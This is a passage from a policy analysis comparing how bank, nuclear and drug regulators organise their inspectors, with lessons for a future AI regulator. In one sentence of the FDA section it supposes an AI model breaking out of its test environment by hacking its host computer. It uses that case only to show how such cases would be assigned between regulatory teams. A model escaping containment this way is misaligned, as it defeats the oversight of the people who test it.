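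A third group of staff works across banks, writing common methods, comparing banks and reviewing whether the joint teams' decisions are consistent. In 2020 the ECB reorganized all three groups. It sorted the joint teams into departments by the banks' business models, so that teams supervising similar banks would work near each other. It also gathered its risk experts into one department that works across banks, and made on-site inspection a separate department. The ECB therefore strengthened grouping both by company and by risk, while keeping a team for every large bank.

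The European Court of Auditors examined the system in 2016. It found that the ECB had set its initial staffing without a detailed analysis of what the work required, and that staff numbers were too low. The ECB relied heavily on national supervisors for staff but had too little control over whom they sent and what skills those people had. National staff also led most on-site inspections, although the system's founders had wanted the ECB to have a strong presence in them. Many of the people doing the work therefore still had a national employer, even though the ECB's structure was meant to separate supervisors from local loyalties.

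In 2023 the same auditors examined how the ECB handled credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. They criticized it for not raising capital requirements in proportion to banks' risks or taking tougher measures when weaknesses persisted. US auditors had made a similar complaint about the company teams at American banks, so the extra layers of comparison had not ended the reluctance to act on known problems.

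### The handover at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March alone. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

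The Fed groups banks by size. For most of its history, Silicon Valley Bank was in the regional group, for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. One supervisor served as its main contact, and most of its examination staff came from a pool that covered small and regional banks. A bank with more than $100 billion gets a dedicated team. According to Banking Exchange's summary of a later investigation, Silicon Valley Bank already had $100 billion in December 2020. But the large-bank group didn't staff a team until the bank formally crossed the threshold.

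That happened in February 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the handover had no defined plan. The regional supervisors were in the middle of their annual ratings, so the two groups agreed that the regional team would finish those in July and then hand over the bank. In March the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people to bring the new team to 20. Washington approved the request in June, but the team still had only 15 people in December 2022. Staff called the sudden change in supervision a "cliff effect".

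The departing supervisors gave both the bank and its parent company a satisfactory overall rating in 2021. In November 2021 the new team sent the bank six findings about liquidity and considered rating the company's governance deficient. But the team and its superiors in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous supervisors had rated the firm satisfactory only a few months before. They put off the ratings until after another examination and issued them in August 2022, about 18 months after the bank changed groups. A deficient rating normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement, and supervisors were still drafting one when the bank failed.

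The new supervisors noticed problems that their predecessors had come to accept, as new supervisors are supposed to. In the chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the Fed's reviewers say that the regional group had rated the company's board and managers "effective" throughout, despite clear signs that governance was not keeping up with growth. The new team also had more people and applied stricter standards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing supervisors. But the old rating influenced decisions even after the supervisors who gave it had left, and this could happen under any rotation scheme in which a new team must justify departing from the last team's view.

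The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. At least a dozen dealt with computer systems, data and cybersecurity, six with liquidity, and one with how the bank modelled interest-rate risk, a central cause of its collapse. The supervisors had been active, but the number of findings is weak evidence of whether they understood the main danger.

Staff elsewhere in the Fed were closer to identifying the problem. According to Tarullo, a model used in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at the bank, but no one followed up. *Additional Topics* describes presentations on unrealized securities losses at internal Fed meetings in September and October 2022. In November the Fed notified the bank of a horizontal liquidity review planned for 2023. On 1 December the company team itself sent senior officials a memorandum describing withdrawals of $49 billion that year and large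 unrealized losses on the bank's bonds. The central staff and the company team each had part of the explanation, and the Fed was slow to combine the parts and act.

Investigators disagree about why. Barr's reviewers partly blamed a change in policy after 2018, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticizing them. Some policymakers' worry that supervisors would apply large-bank standards too early also discouraged preparation for the handover. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general put more of the blame on supervisory staff and did not accept that a less assertive culture had caused the failures. Both explanations can be true, because a demanding standard of proof does the most harm when the staff who must meet it are few or new to the bank.

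The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) recommended a written handover process with a timeline for forming the new team and joint reviews by the old and new teams before responsibility for a bank passes between them. These measures are much cheaper than a new structure, but the regulator must pay two teams to work on the same bank for a while, which is hard when staff are short. The Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while banking assets grew by 37%.

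The Fed's staff in Washington did not catch the problem either. For 2022, they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the team's superior ability. The same staff took part in supervisory decisions and graded the Reserve Bank's performance, and the reviewers warned that this could lead local supervisors to defer to them. Centralising judgement can therefore create a second kind of deference, to headquarters rather than to the bank.

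### Turnover at Northern Rock

In an earlier British case, the team responsible for a bank kept changing. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, depended on borrowing from financial markets more than on customers' deposits. When those markets froze in 2007, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and the government later nationalized it. The bank's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), asked its own internal auditors to review its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007.

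Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock in less than three years, partly because the FSA reorganized so often, The Independent reported. A US embassy cable of April 2008, republished in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), lists high turnover among the bank's supervisors, inadequate staffing and infrequent contact among the failings the audit found. Key meetings went unrecorded, according to Risk.net's *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. New staff would therefore have had trouble finding out what their predecessors had asked the bank and what it had answered.

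The FSA did have a central panel that reviewed each team's assessment of its bank. But it did not require teams to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so the panel could not see how much more Northern Rock relied on market funding than its peers did. About eighteen months before Northern Rock needed rescuing, a panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

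Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (quoted in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). His caution is reasonable, since a regulator that understood the bank's funding might still have expected the markets to stay open. The auditors' findings are stronger evidence about how the FSA lost knowledge than about what would have saved the bank.

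A specialist who didn't know the managers could have seen from simple comparisons that Silicon Valley Bank had far more uninsured deposits than other banks and that Northern Rock relied more on market funding. It takes more familiarity with a bank to find out why it is different, whether its managers have a workable plan and whether they have kept earlier promises. The 2009 test succeeded partly because specialists and company examiners worked on the same banks at the same time. At Northern Rock, the central panel received poor information from the company team and added little. The evidence suggests that cross-bank reviews depend on knowledge of each company and cannot replace it.

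### Tarullo's assessment of supervision

Tarullo asks whether supervision can do what it must for the banking rules to work. Regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so they regulate things they can measure, such as capital. Banks can satisfy such rules while becoming riskier. Early international rules, for example, required no capital for lending commitments that lasted up to one year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. Supervisors are supposed to notice when a bank follows a rule but defeats its purpose.

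He thinks supervision does real good, at least when an agency's leaders support it, but he also thinks serious failures are likely to recur because of the way agencies work. Regulatory capture plays a smaller part in his explanation than in Kwak's. He accepts that some examiners adopt bankers' views or hope for jobs in banking, but he doubts that this is a general cause. He puts more weight on examiners' careers inside their own agency.

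If an agency's leaders see a danger spreading across the industry, they may tell every company team to check for it. They have a wider view than any single team and may be right about the danger. But the instruction is added to a list of earlier priorities, and examiners learn that completing the list is the safest way to satisfy their superiors. An examiner who spends a month on an odd feature of one bank has less time for the list and may have trouble getting approval to act. Supervisors told Tarullo that a bank's failure usually seems unlikely and distant, while the consequences of departing from the leaders' priorities are immediate.

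Horizontal work can therefore weaken company teams even when it is done well. If the centre sets most of the questions, the teams become better at answering those questions and worse at finding new ones. Examiners may also issue needless minor findings to prove that they have checked each item on the centre's list. Tarullo's evidence comes mainly from case studies and his own conversations, so it makes these effects plausible but gives little indication of how often they occur.

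Outsiders are poorly placed to correct the balance. A bank can complain to examiners' superiors or to Congress when examiners ask too much of it, but often nobody knows they have asked too little until the bank is in trouble. In 2006, members of both parties in Congress attacked guidance meant to restrain commercial property lending. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after large losses on such loans.

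Tarullo thinks clearer deadlines for deciding on examiners' concerns would help a little. He rejects paying examiners according to their bank's market value, because investors cannot price risks they can't see and because it is hard to credit or blame one person for a bank's fate. He thinks the most promising option may be an AI system that searches confidential and public information for unusual risks. Supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record what they did about it. He admits this is speculative, but the recording requirement addresses the failure to follow up Washington's warning about Silicon Valley Bank.

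### The Fed's changes in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has narrowed its supervision. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, wants examiners to focus on "material financial risks", according to Fortune (2025). Her staff set out the new approach in an October 2025 memorandum and expanded it the following April. The Fed also announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by about 30%.

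Under the April memorandum, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), the groups supervising large banks must stop conducting horizontal reviews unless the deputy director of supervision decides that a particular review's benefits exceed its costs. When a review goes ahead, examiners must judge banks against the Fed's expectations instead of the best bank in the group, and the banks receive the comparisons in confidence.

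The second rule has some merit, because supervisors who treat one bank's method as the standard may force other banks to adopt procedures they do not need. Tarullo agrees that some limit was justified if examiners were using the reviews this way, but he considers the approval requirement a much broader restriction. The requirement also makes reviews hardest to justify when they would be most useful, because the deputy director must estimate a comparison's benefit before anyone has made it.

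Other changes make the Fed's teams rely more on others' work. Under the April memorandum, they should normally accept the work of a bank's main regulator instead of examining the bank themselves. They should also accept internal auditors' findings that a bank has fixed a problem, unless supervisors have judged those auditors ineffective. This avoids duplicated work, but the exception applies only after supervisors have discovered the weakness. At Silicon Valley Bank, it would have applied from May 2022, when examiners found the bank's internal audit seriously weak.

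The Fed also changed its rating system in November 2025 so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with a deficient rating for governance and controls if its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would apparently have qualified on its August 2022 ratings. Bowman commissioned a new report on the bank's failure and said in September 2026 that the early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors, according to Campbell (2026), *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*.

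She has also changed how the Fed groups its staff. In June she completed a reorganization of the supervision division in Washington, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026), and in October she announced a larger change. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed will divide bank supervision into five regions that follow state lines, with one regional leader in charge, and will raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Grouping by region uses place, one of the four bases that Simon discussed, and may make responsibility clearer within each region. But the bank most like Silicon Valley Bank might be in another region, and examiners would still need a horizontal review to compare the two.

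## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Like resident bank examiners, they work among the same managers and technicians every day. But residents do not make the final decision on how serious a major fault is or how the NRC responds, and NRC staff based elsewhere do much of the work on fire protection, radiation and security. The NRC has used this mixed structure for more than forty years. During that time, residents worked beside a badly corroded reactor without recognizing the danger.

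### Site staff, visiting specialists and licensing engineers

According to the NRC, resident inspectors read operators' logs in the control room, watch tests and repairs, walk through the plant, and check that the company has fixed the problems listed in its own records. They also hear safety complaints from employees and give the agency its first assessment when something goes wrong.

Each resident office reports to a branch in one of four regional offices. According to NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, one division in each region groups its staff by plant, and each of its branches manages the residents at a few sites. Davis-Besse in Ohio, for example, shares a branch with Perry, Fermi and Dresden. A second division groups its staff by subject. Its engineers inspect fire protection and electrical systems, and other staff cover radiation, security, emergency planning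 or the licensing of reactor operators. These risk-domain teams travel from plant to plant, and residents can ask them for technical help.

A resident office has a narrower view than a company team, because it covers one plant and some companies run many. If a company cuts maintenance budgets at all its plants, the residents at each plant see only the local effects, and staff at a regional office or headquarters have to notice the pattern.

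Engineers at headquarters handle licensing. They decide whether a plant may change its design or run beyond its original licence term, while resident inspectors check that it complies with its licence. A national scheduling team now assigns inspectors across all four regions, which should reduce disputes over specialists' time.

### From a resident's notebook to the agency's response

Suppose a resident learns that mechanics fitted the wrong bearing to an emergency cooling pump, so the pump would have failed in an accident. She tells the plant's operators. Whatever the NRC concludes about the fault's importance, the company must repair the pump and record the problem in its corrective action programme, the plant's internal system for logging faults and tracking repairs.

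The resident then asks whether the company should have foreseen and prevented the mistake. If so, she and her branch chief decide whether the problem is "more than minor". The NRC normally leaves minor problems out of its public inspection reports. A more-than-minor problem becomes a finding, which the NRC rates by colour. Most findings pass a set of screening questions and are rated Green, meaning very low safety significance. This one fails the screening because the pump could not do its job, so it goes to a senior reactor analyst, a risk specialist at the regional office.

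The analyst uses a computer model of the plant to estimate how much the fault added to the risk of damage to the reactor core. In simplified form:

added risk = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × days with the fault ÷ 365

If the fault raised the frequency from 2 in 100,000 per year to 8 in 100,000 and lasted 40 days, the added risk is about 6.6 in a million. A finding is Green if the added risk is below 1 in a million, White from there up to 1 in 100,000, Yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and Red above that. The pump finding is therefore White. It would have been Green if the fault had lasted only five days, so the result depends heavily on when the mechanics fitted the bearing, and the resident may be the best person to find that out. Findings on security and emergency planning mostly go through decision charts, because their risk can't be calculated with the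 reactor model.

A panel of regional and headquarters managers reviews the analyst's work. If the provisional colour is White or worse, the company can contest it in writing or at a meeting before the NRC decides the final colour. A table called the Action Matrix then largely determines the NRC's response. A single White finding leads to an extra inspection of the cause and the repair. Yellow or Red findings, or a build-up of White ones, lead to larger inspections and involve more senior officials. In the table's most serious category, the NRC keeps the plant shut. Of 95 reactors, 90 were in the best category for 2025 and five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

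Residents therefore have the most discretion at the start, when they choose what to look at and whether to treat a small problem as more than minor. They have much less once a problem looks serious. The NRC designed the process this way in 2000 because critics had called its previous rating system inconsistent and highly subjective.

The Green findings show how much the remaining discretion matters. In NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff separated findings identified by inspectors from those revealed by equipment failures. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more from 2021 to 2024. The pandemic explains the low point in 2020, when inspectors could do less. But the NRC had also trained inspectors in 2015 to apply the more-than-minor test consistently, after a gap between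 regions peaked in 2013. Equipment failures don't depend on inspectors' judgment, so part of the steeper fall probably reflects a change in what inspectors recorded rather than a change in the plants.

### Origins and expansion

In the early 1970s inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). A trial that began in June 1974 based two inspectors where they could cover four reactor sites between them. The NRC adopted resident inspection in 1977 and assigned 20 resident inspectors in 1978. It wanted to know more about the plants' condition, check companies' work for itself and respond faster to accidents.

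In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at first slowed the programme, because the NRC needed inspectors for the emergency. By the end of September it had 40 resident inspectors on site, short of its goal of 49, but it planned to have 157 a year later, according to the agency. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In 2022 the NRC had about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

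### Limits on tenure, friendships and money

A resident inspector may stay at one plant for up to seven years. The NRC's earlier limit was five years, the same as for heads of large-bank teams. The longer limit gives more weight to keeping knowledge in the usual trade-off over rotation, and it lets inspectors' families move less often.

Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC has rules about their private lives. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any existing relationship with plant staff or contractors. General federal rules limit the gifts they may accept from a company they regulate to $20 at a time and $50 a year. The NRC also bars its inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in the nuclear companies on a list it keeps.

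Managers are supposed to visit plants and watch how inspectors behave. The NRC's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* gives industry feedback as one reason for this policy. The NRC thus guards against inspectors who are unfair to companies as well as those who are too friendly. When it reissued the chapter, the NRC (2025) noted that the commissioners had ordered staff in 1991 to collect companies' feedback and report on it every year. As in banking, such feedback seldom exposes leniency.

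### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel when it leaks. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid found that years of acid corrosion had opened a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only the lid's stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held in the high-pressure water.

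The residents had seen symptoms of it. From 1999, rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors near the reactor so fast that workers had to change them every day or two instead of monthly. Workers also had to keep cleaning boric acid off the air coolers. The cooling system leaked water faster than before, though still within the legal limit. In September 2002, an NRC task force reviewing the incident reported that the agency had failed to connect such facts or follow up on leaks and cracks at other plants. It also found that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had not given safety enough attention.

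The residents failed largely because they lacked expertise. NRC inspectors had little training in boric acid corrosion, and many engineers believed that acid on such a hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. French engineers had found nozzle cracking a decade earlier, and a specialist who followed such cases at other plants would have had more reason to ask where the rust came from.

The task force also found that the NRC had been short of staff. For about a year from late 1998 the plant had one resident instead of two, and a regional post that supported the residents was empty for long periods. Regional managers were busy with plants that seemed to be in worse trouble, while Davis-Besse had a reputation for good performance.

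Information also failed to reach the people who could use it. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, plant staff wrote up heavy boric acid deposits on the lid, and one of their reports included a photograph of rust-coloured streaks. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported in 2003 that NRC inspectors at the plant had access to this material but did not recognize its importance or alert their managers. FirstEnergy also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. It agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries later convicted two former employees.

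The best evidence of deference to the company is a decision made at NRC headquarters. After engineers found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant in 2001, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to delay the Davis-Besse inspection until a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. Headquarters staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that staff had made this decision largely to limit the company's financial losses, and that they had in effect demanded proof that the plant was unsafe before they would shut it down. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these conclusions.

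If the Inspector General was right, the officials who gave way to the company had little daily contact with it. The resident inspectors may have grown used to rust, but inspectors who knew little about corrosion would have acted the same way, so the case is weak evidence that the company had captured the residents. Moving them out of the plant would not have changed the decision at headquarters, but a corrosion specialist working with them might have exposed the damage before headquarters had to decide.

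### Vacancies and measures of objectivity

The NRC offers residents a special pay scale and relocation and retention payments, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Even so, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025. That was an improvement on earlier years, but one vacancy still halves the staff of a two-person office.

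The NRC as a whole has been losing staff too. GAO's *Nuclear Power* puts the net loss at about 500 employees from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In 2024, Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026, the NRC had awarded 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses but had not used the other two powers. GAO's figures cover all NRC staff, so they do not show how many inspectors left.

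Aird also reported that the NRC had missed its target on "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", a measure of whether residents gain experience beyond their own plant. He attributed this to the government shutdown in late 2025, which is plausible because several other measures worsened at the same time. Seeing other plants may well improve an inspector's judgement, but the measure is no better as evidence about capture than the OCC's rotation figures were.

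### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the NRC, which told the agency to revise its inspection programme to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. Congress had already asked for more efficient oversight in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed the largest change to the programme since it began in 2000, a 38% cut in routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site.

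| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The NRC staff kept two residents at each site and mostly cut the hours of visiting specialists. Residents' own inspections account for a net 232 of the 773 hours cut. To fill the time, residents will spend an estimated 40 to 80 hours a year on engineering inspections and about 60 on subjects such as security and emergency planning. The NRC is therefore relying more on inspectors who know the site and less on subject specialists, although Davis-Besse had been short of specialist knowledge.

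NRC staff based the case for cuts on the industry's record. Events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. These trends are evidence that plants run better than before, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from inspection or whether it would last with fewer inspectors. The staff themselves warned that smaller teams might miss hidden design faults and take longer to notice declining performance.

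Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners who run the agency, thought the staff had understated the cut by comparing the current hours with those of 2000. According to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, the total had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours around 2007–2012. The proposal cut hours by almost half from that peak.

He also opposed the staff's plan to abolish a visiting team that checked every two years whether each plant was finding and fixing its own problems. Inspections of this subject had produced 972 findings in ten years, 12 of them White, and none of those 12 had come from the visiting team. The staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to catch serious faults in their daily work. Crowell replied that the team's job was to judge whether the plant's system for correcting faults worked, so that small problems never became White findings.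 He wanted inspectors not assigned to the site to do this, to keep it objective. The staff's count suggests that daily presence is good for finding individual faults, but it is a poor measure of how well the visiting team judged plants' systems for correcting them.

The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026. They kept the visiting team but made it smaller and sent it every three years, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Their staff had proposed cutting engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners cut them further, to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 hours a year. They also ordered training for residents in the work they would take over from specialists. The new programme took effect on 1 July.

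The commissioners also raised the threshold for a finding. A problem must now have an actual effect, such as making safety equipment unavailable, before it counts as more than minor. Companies must still correct minor problems, but fewer problems will appear in public reports. The NRC's Region III office, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff paper. Crowell supported the new threshold as clearer and more consistent, but wanted the NRC to check how companies handled the problems that no longer became findings. His concern fits what happened at Davis-Besse, where the leak rate rose for years without crossing a limit. The 2026 plan also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

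Under a separate decision in April 2026, companies will run the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will only observe. The NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

According to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026), all four regions now report to a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which the NRC's operations chief, Mike King, expected to make inspections more consistent. In an April 2026 version of the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, the regions kept routine decisions and the new office took higher-level ones. Investigators, who had worked in their own office, also moved under the same director as the inspectors. This should help the two groups share information, but it leaves the investigators less separate from the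 programme whose cases they handle.

Another new office licenses advanced reactors, and the commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's priorities shift. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for concentrating on new plants and neglecting those already running. In a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC how it would detect unintended harm from the combined effect of these changes.

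### Features that depend on a physical plant

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can learn a lot by walking around, because the hazard is in the building and often leaves visible traces such as rust, smoke or a valve in the wrong position. The NRC sees less need for inspectors to be on site when their work is mostly reading documents. It will do some radiation inspections remotely, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. An inspector at an AI developer could watch how people behave and ask them questions, but would see little of the model's dangers by looking around the office.

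The scoring system depends even more on the plant. Analysts can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk because they have a model of the reactor and decades of data on similar pumps. Nobody has an equivalent model for estimating how much a missing AI safeguard adds to the probability of catastrophe. An AI regulator could still have a panel score the fault instead of the inspector who found it, but the panel would have to rely on judgement, whereas the NRC can often calculate the risk.

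Stable designs also keep the inspectors' knowledge useful. When NRC staff reviewed the programme for 2026, they concluded that the inspection areas chosen in 1999 still suited the existing reactors. They justified fewer engineering inspections partly on the grounds that companies now tend to preserve a plant's design rather than modify it. If an AI developer replaced its main model within months, much of an inspector's technical knowledge would be out of date long before a seven-year posting ended, though knowledge of the company's managers would last longer.

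The rules on inspectors' friendships and money, and the pairing of resident inspectors with visiting specialists, do not depend on reactor technology. But the NRC has committed to two residents per site only at the existing large plants, and in February 2026 its staff were still working out whether advanced reactors should have any.

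## Drug review divisions at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. It groups its drug reviewers by disease area rather than by company. For example, cancer specialists review every company's cancer drugs, and neurology specialists review every company's Alzheimer's drugs. Few large regulators have gone so far in grouping staff by subject, so the FDA is a good test of whether this protects staff from capture. If it does, reviewers should rarely become close to a single company or keep supporting a product after evidence of harm appears. Critics have accused FDA staff of both, most prominently over the painkiller Vioxx and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

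### From application to decision

A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, and Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). The company then submits an application, an enormous file of trial results and manufacturing data.

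The application goes to the division in the Office of New Drugs that handles the disease. According to the FDA, a project manager is the company's main contact, plans the review with the team and tracks its progress. Physicians in the division judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and toxicologists study the animal tests. The statisticians belong to the separate Office of Biostatistics, and the chemists who check how the company makes the drug belong to the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality. A statistician on an Alzheimer's application therefore works with the neurologists but reports to other statisticians. This is a kind of mixed structure, but neither the disease divisions nor the specialist offices are responsible for particular companies.

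Under an older FDA timetable, the team had to share its early findings by the end of the fifth month, brief the official who would sign the decision, and finish its main reviews by the end of the eighth month. For priority applications, the deadlines were the third and fifth months. The official who signs is usually a physician who heads the division or the office above it. In difficult cases, the FDA also consults a committee of outside experts, whose advice it generally follows but can reject.

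Since 1992, companies have helped pay for this work through fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA has accepted goals for how quickly it decides. In the 2005 fiscal year, fees supplied $57.2 million of the $110.6 million that the Office of New Drugs spent, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006). Kwak counts an agency's dependence on industry money as a route to material capture. Regrouping the staff does not reduce that dependence.

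### The 2019 reorganization

In 2019 the FDA increased the number of offices overseeing drug reviews from six to eight and the number of clinical divisions from 19 to 27. It also created six divisions for non-clinical work (Brennan, 2019, *OND Reorganization Continues Apace*). According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, each office has two to six divisions, and the cancer office is the largest.

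The FDA wanted to group related diseases and give each division a clearer area of expertise, partly to speed up clinical trials, according to the ACRP (2019), an association of clinical research professionals. Managers also needed to spread a growing workload, according to Pink Sheet's *US Office Of New Drugs Revamp Taking Shape* (2018). The same publication reported that diseases had proved hard to classify. For example, a drug for a rare inherited nerve disorder could reasonably go to specialists in rare diseases or to neurologists.

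An AI regulator with risk-domain teams would have the same difficulty. If a model broke out of its test environment by hacking the computer it ran on, both the cyber team and the loss-of-control team could claim the case. The regulator would need a rule for assigning such cases, or each team might leave them to the other.

### Field inspectors

Separate staff inspect drug factories and clinical trial sites. For decades the FDA grouped these inspectors by geography, and one inspector might cover several kinds of product. In 2017 it regrouped them by product so that those who inspect drug factories could concentrate on that work.

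On 1 October 2024, the FDA replaced its Office of Regulatory Affairs with a new field operations office. *FDA pulls the trigger on major agency reorganization* (Al-Faruque, 2024) connects the change to criticism of how the agency handled the 2022 infant formula crisis. FDA leaders had said they would reassign 1,500 of the old office's staff, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals.

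The FDA then decided to undo the specialization. NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* reports that field inspectors who oversee medical products and clinical trials would become generalists working across several industries under a plan called Simple Reform, scheduled for 1 October 2026. The plan leaves the rules for companies unchanged and does not affect the food programme, but Food Safety Tech expects it to change inspections greatly in practice. The FDA (2026) describes its new approach to inspections as more aligned, risk-informed and transparent.

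Generalists are easier to schedule when staff are short. They could also follow one company's habits from its drug plant to its device plant, which specialists can't easily do. But contamination in a sterile drug line and a fault in a pacemaker's software take different knowledge to recognize. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust for years without knowing what it meant, and an inspector who covers several industries will more often miss the meaning of what they see. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether the same inspector should return to the same plant, using medical-device factories.

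The FDA is also sending inspectors out more selectively. RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* describes a policy under which staff decide, based on risk, whether a new drug needs an inspection before approval, and may use other methods instead of a visit.

### Vioxx and the drug safety office

Merck withdrew its widely used arthritis painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. At a Senate hearing that November, critics accused the FDA of acting too slowly on evidence it had obtained in 2001. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, testified that the divisions that had approved drugs were the greatest obstacle to dealing with their dangers.

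Congress asked GAO to examine how the two offices worked together. GAO found that the offices differed greatly in resources and even more in power.

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, fiscal year 2005 | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Share of spending from company fees | 52% | 28% |
| Evidence it mainly used | Clinical trials | Reports of harm and studies of patients in ordinary care |
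| Role after a drug's approval | Decides what to do | Advises |

If doctors reported liver failure in patients taking a drug, the safety office analysed the reports and wrote to the division that had approved it. That division decided whether to strengthen the label, restrict sales or seek a withdrawal. A good argument for this arrangement is that the division's physicians knew the disease and the alternative treatments, and could weigh the harm against the benefits. But the same officials had to decide whether their own approval had been a mistake.

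GAO found that the safety office had little control over its work or what became of it. Its main surveillance division completed about 600 analyses in the 2004 fiscal year. The Office of New Drugs had requested 71% of them, and the division had initiated only 7% itself. Several safety staff said their advice fell into a "black hole" because the approving divisions sometimes did not reply. The safety office kept no systematic record of its staff's recommendations or whether anyone had acted on them. The office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years.

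The divisions that approved drugs also controlled who spoke to most of the FDA's outside advisers. In 2002 safety staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver damage. The division responsible for the drug thought their analysis was poor and did not let them present it to the advisers in March 2003. In February 2004 the FDA stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. Managers considered the finding too preliminary and sent the data to outside experts for another review. That October the FDA asked for its strongest type of warning on all antidepressants. The heads of the drug centre and the Office of New Drugs later told GAO that restricting him had been a mistake.

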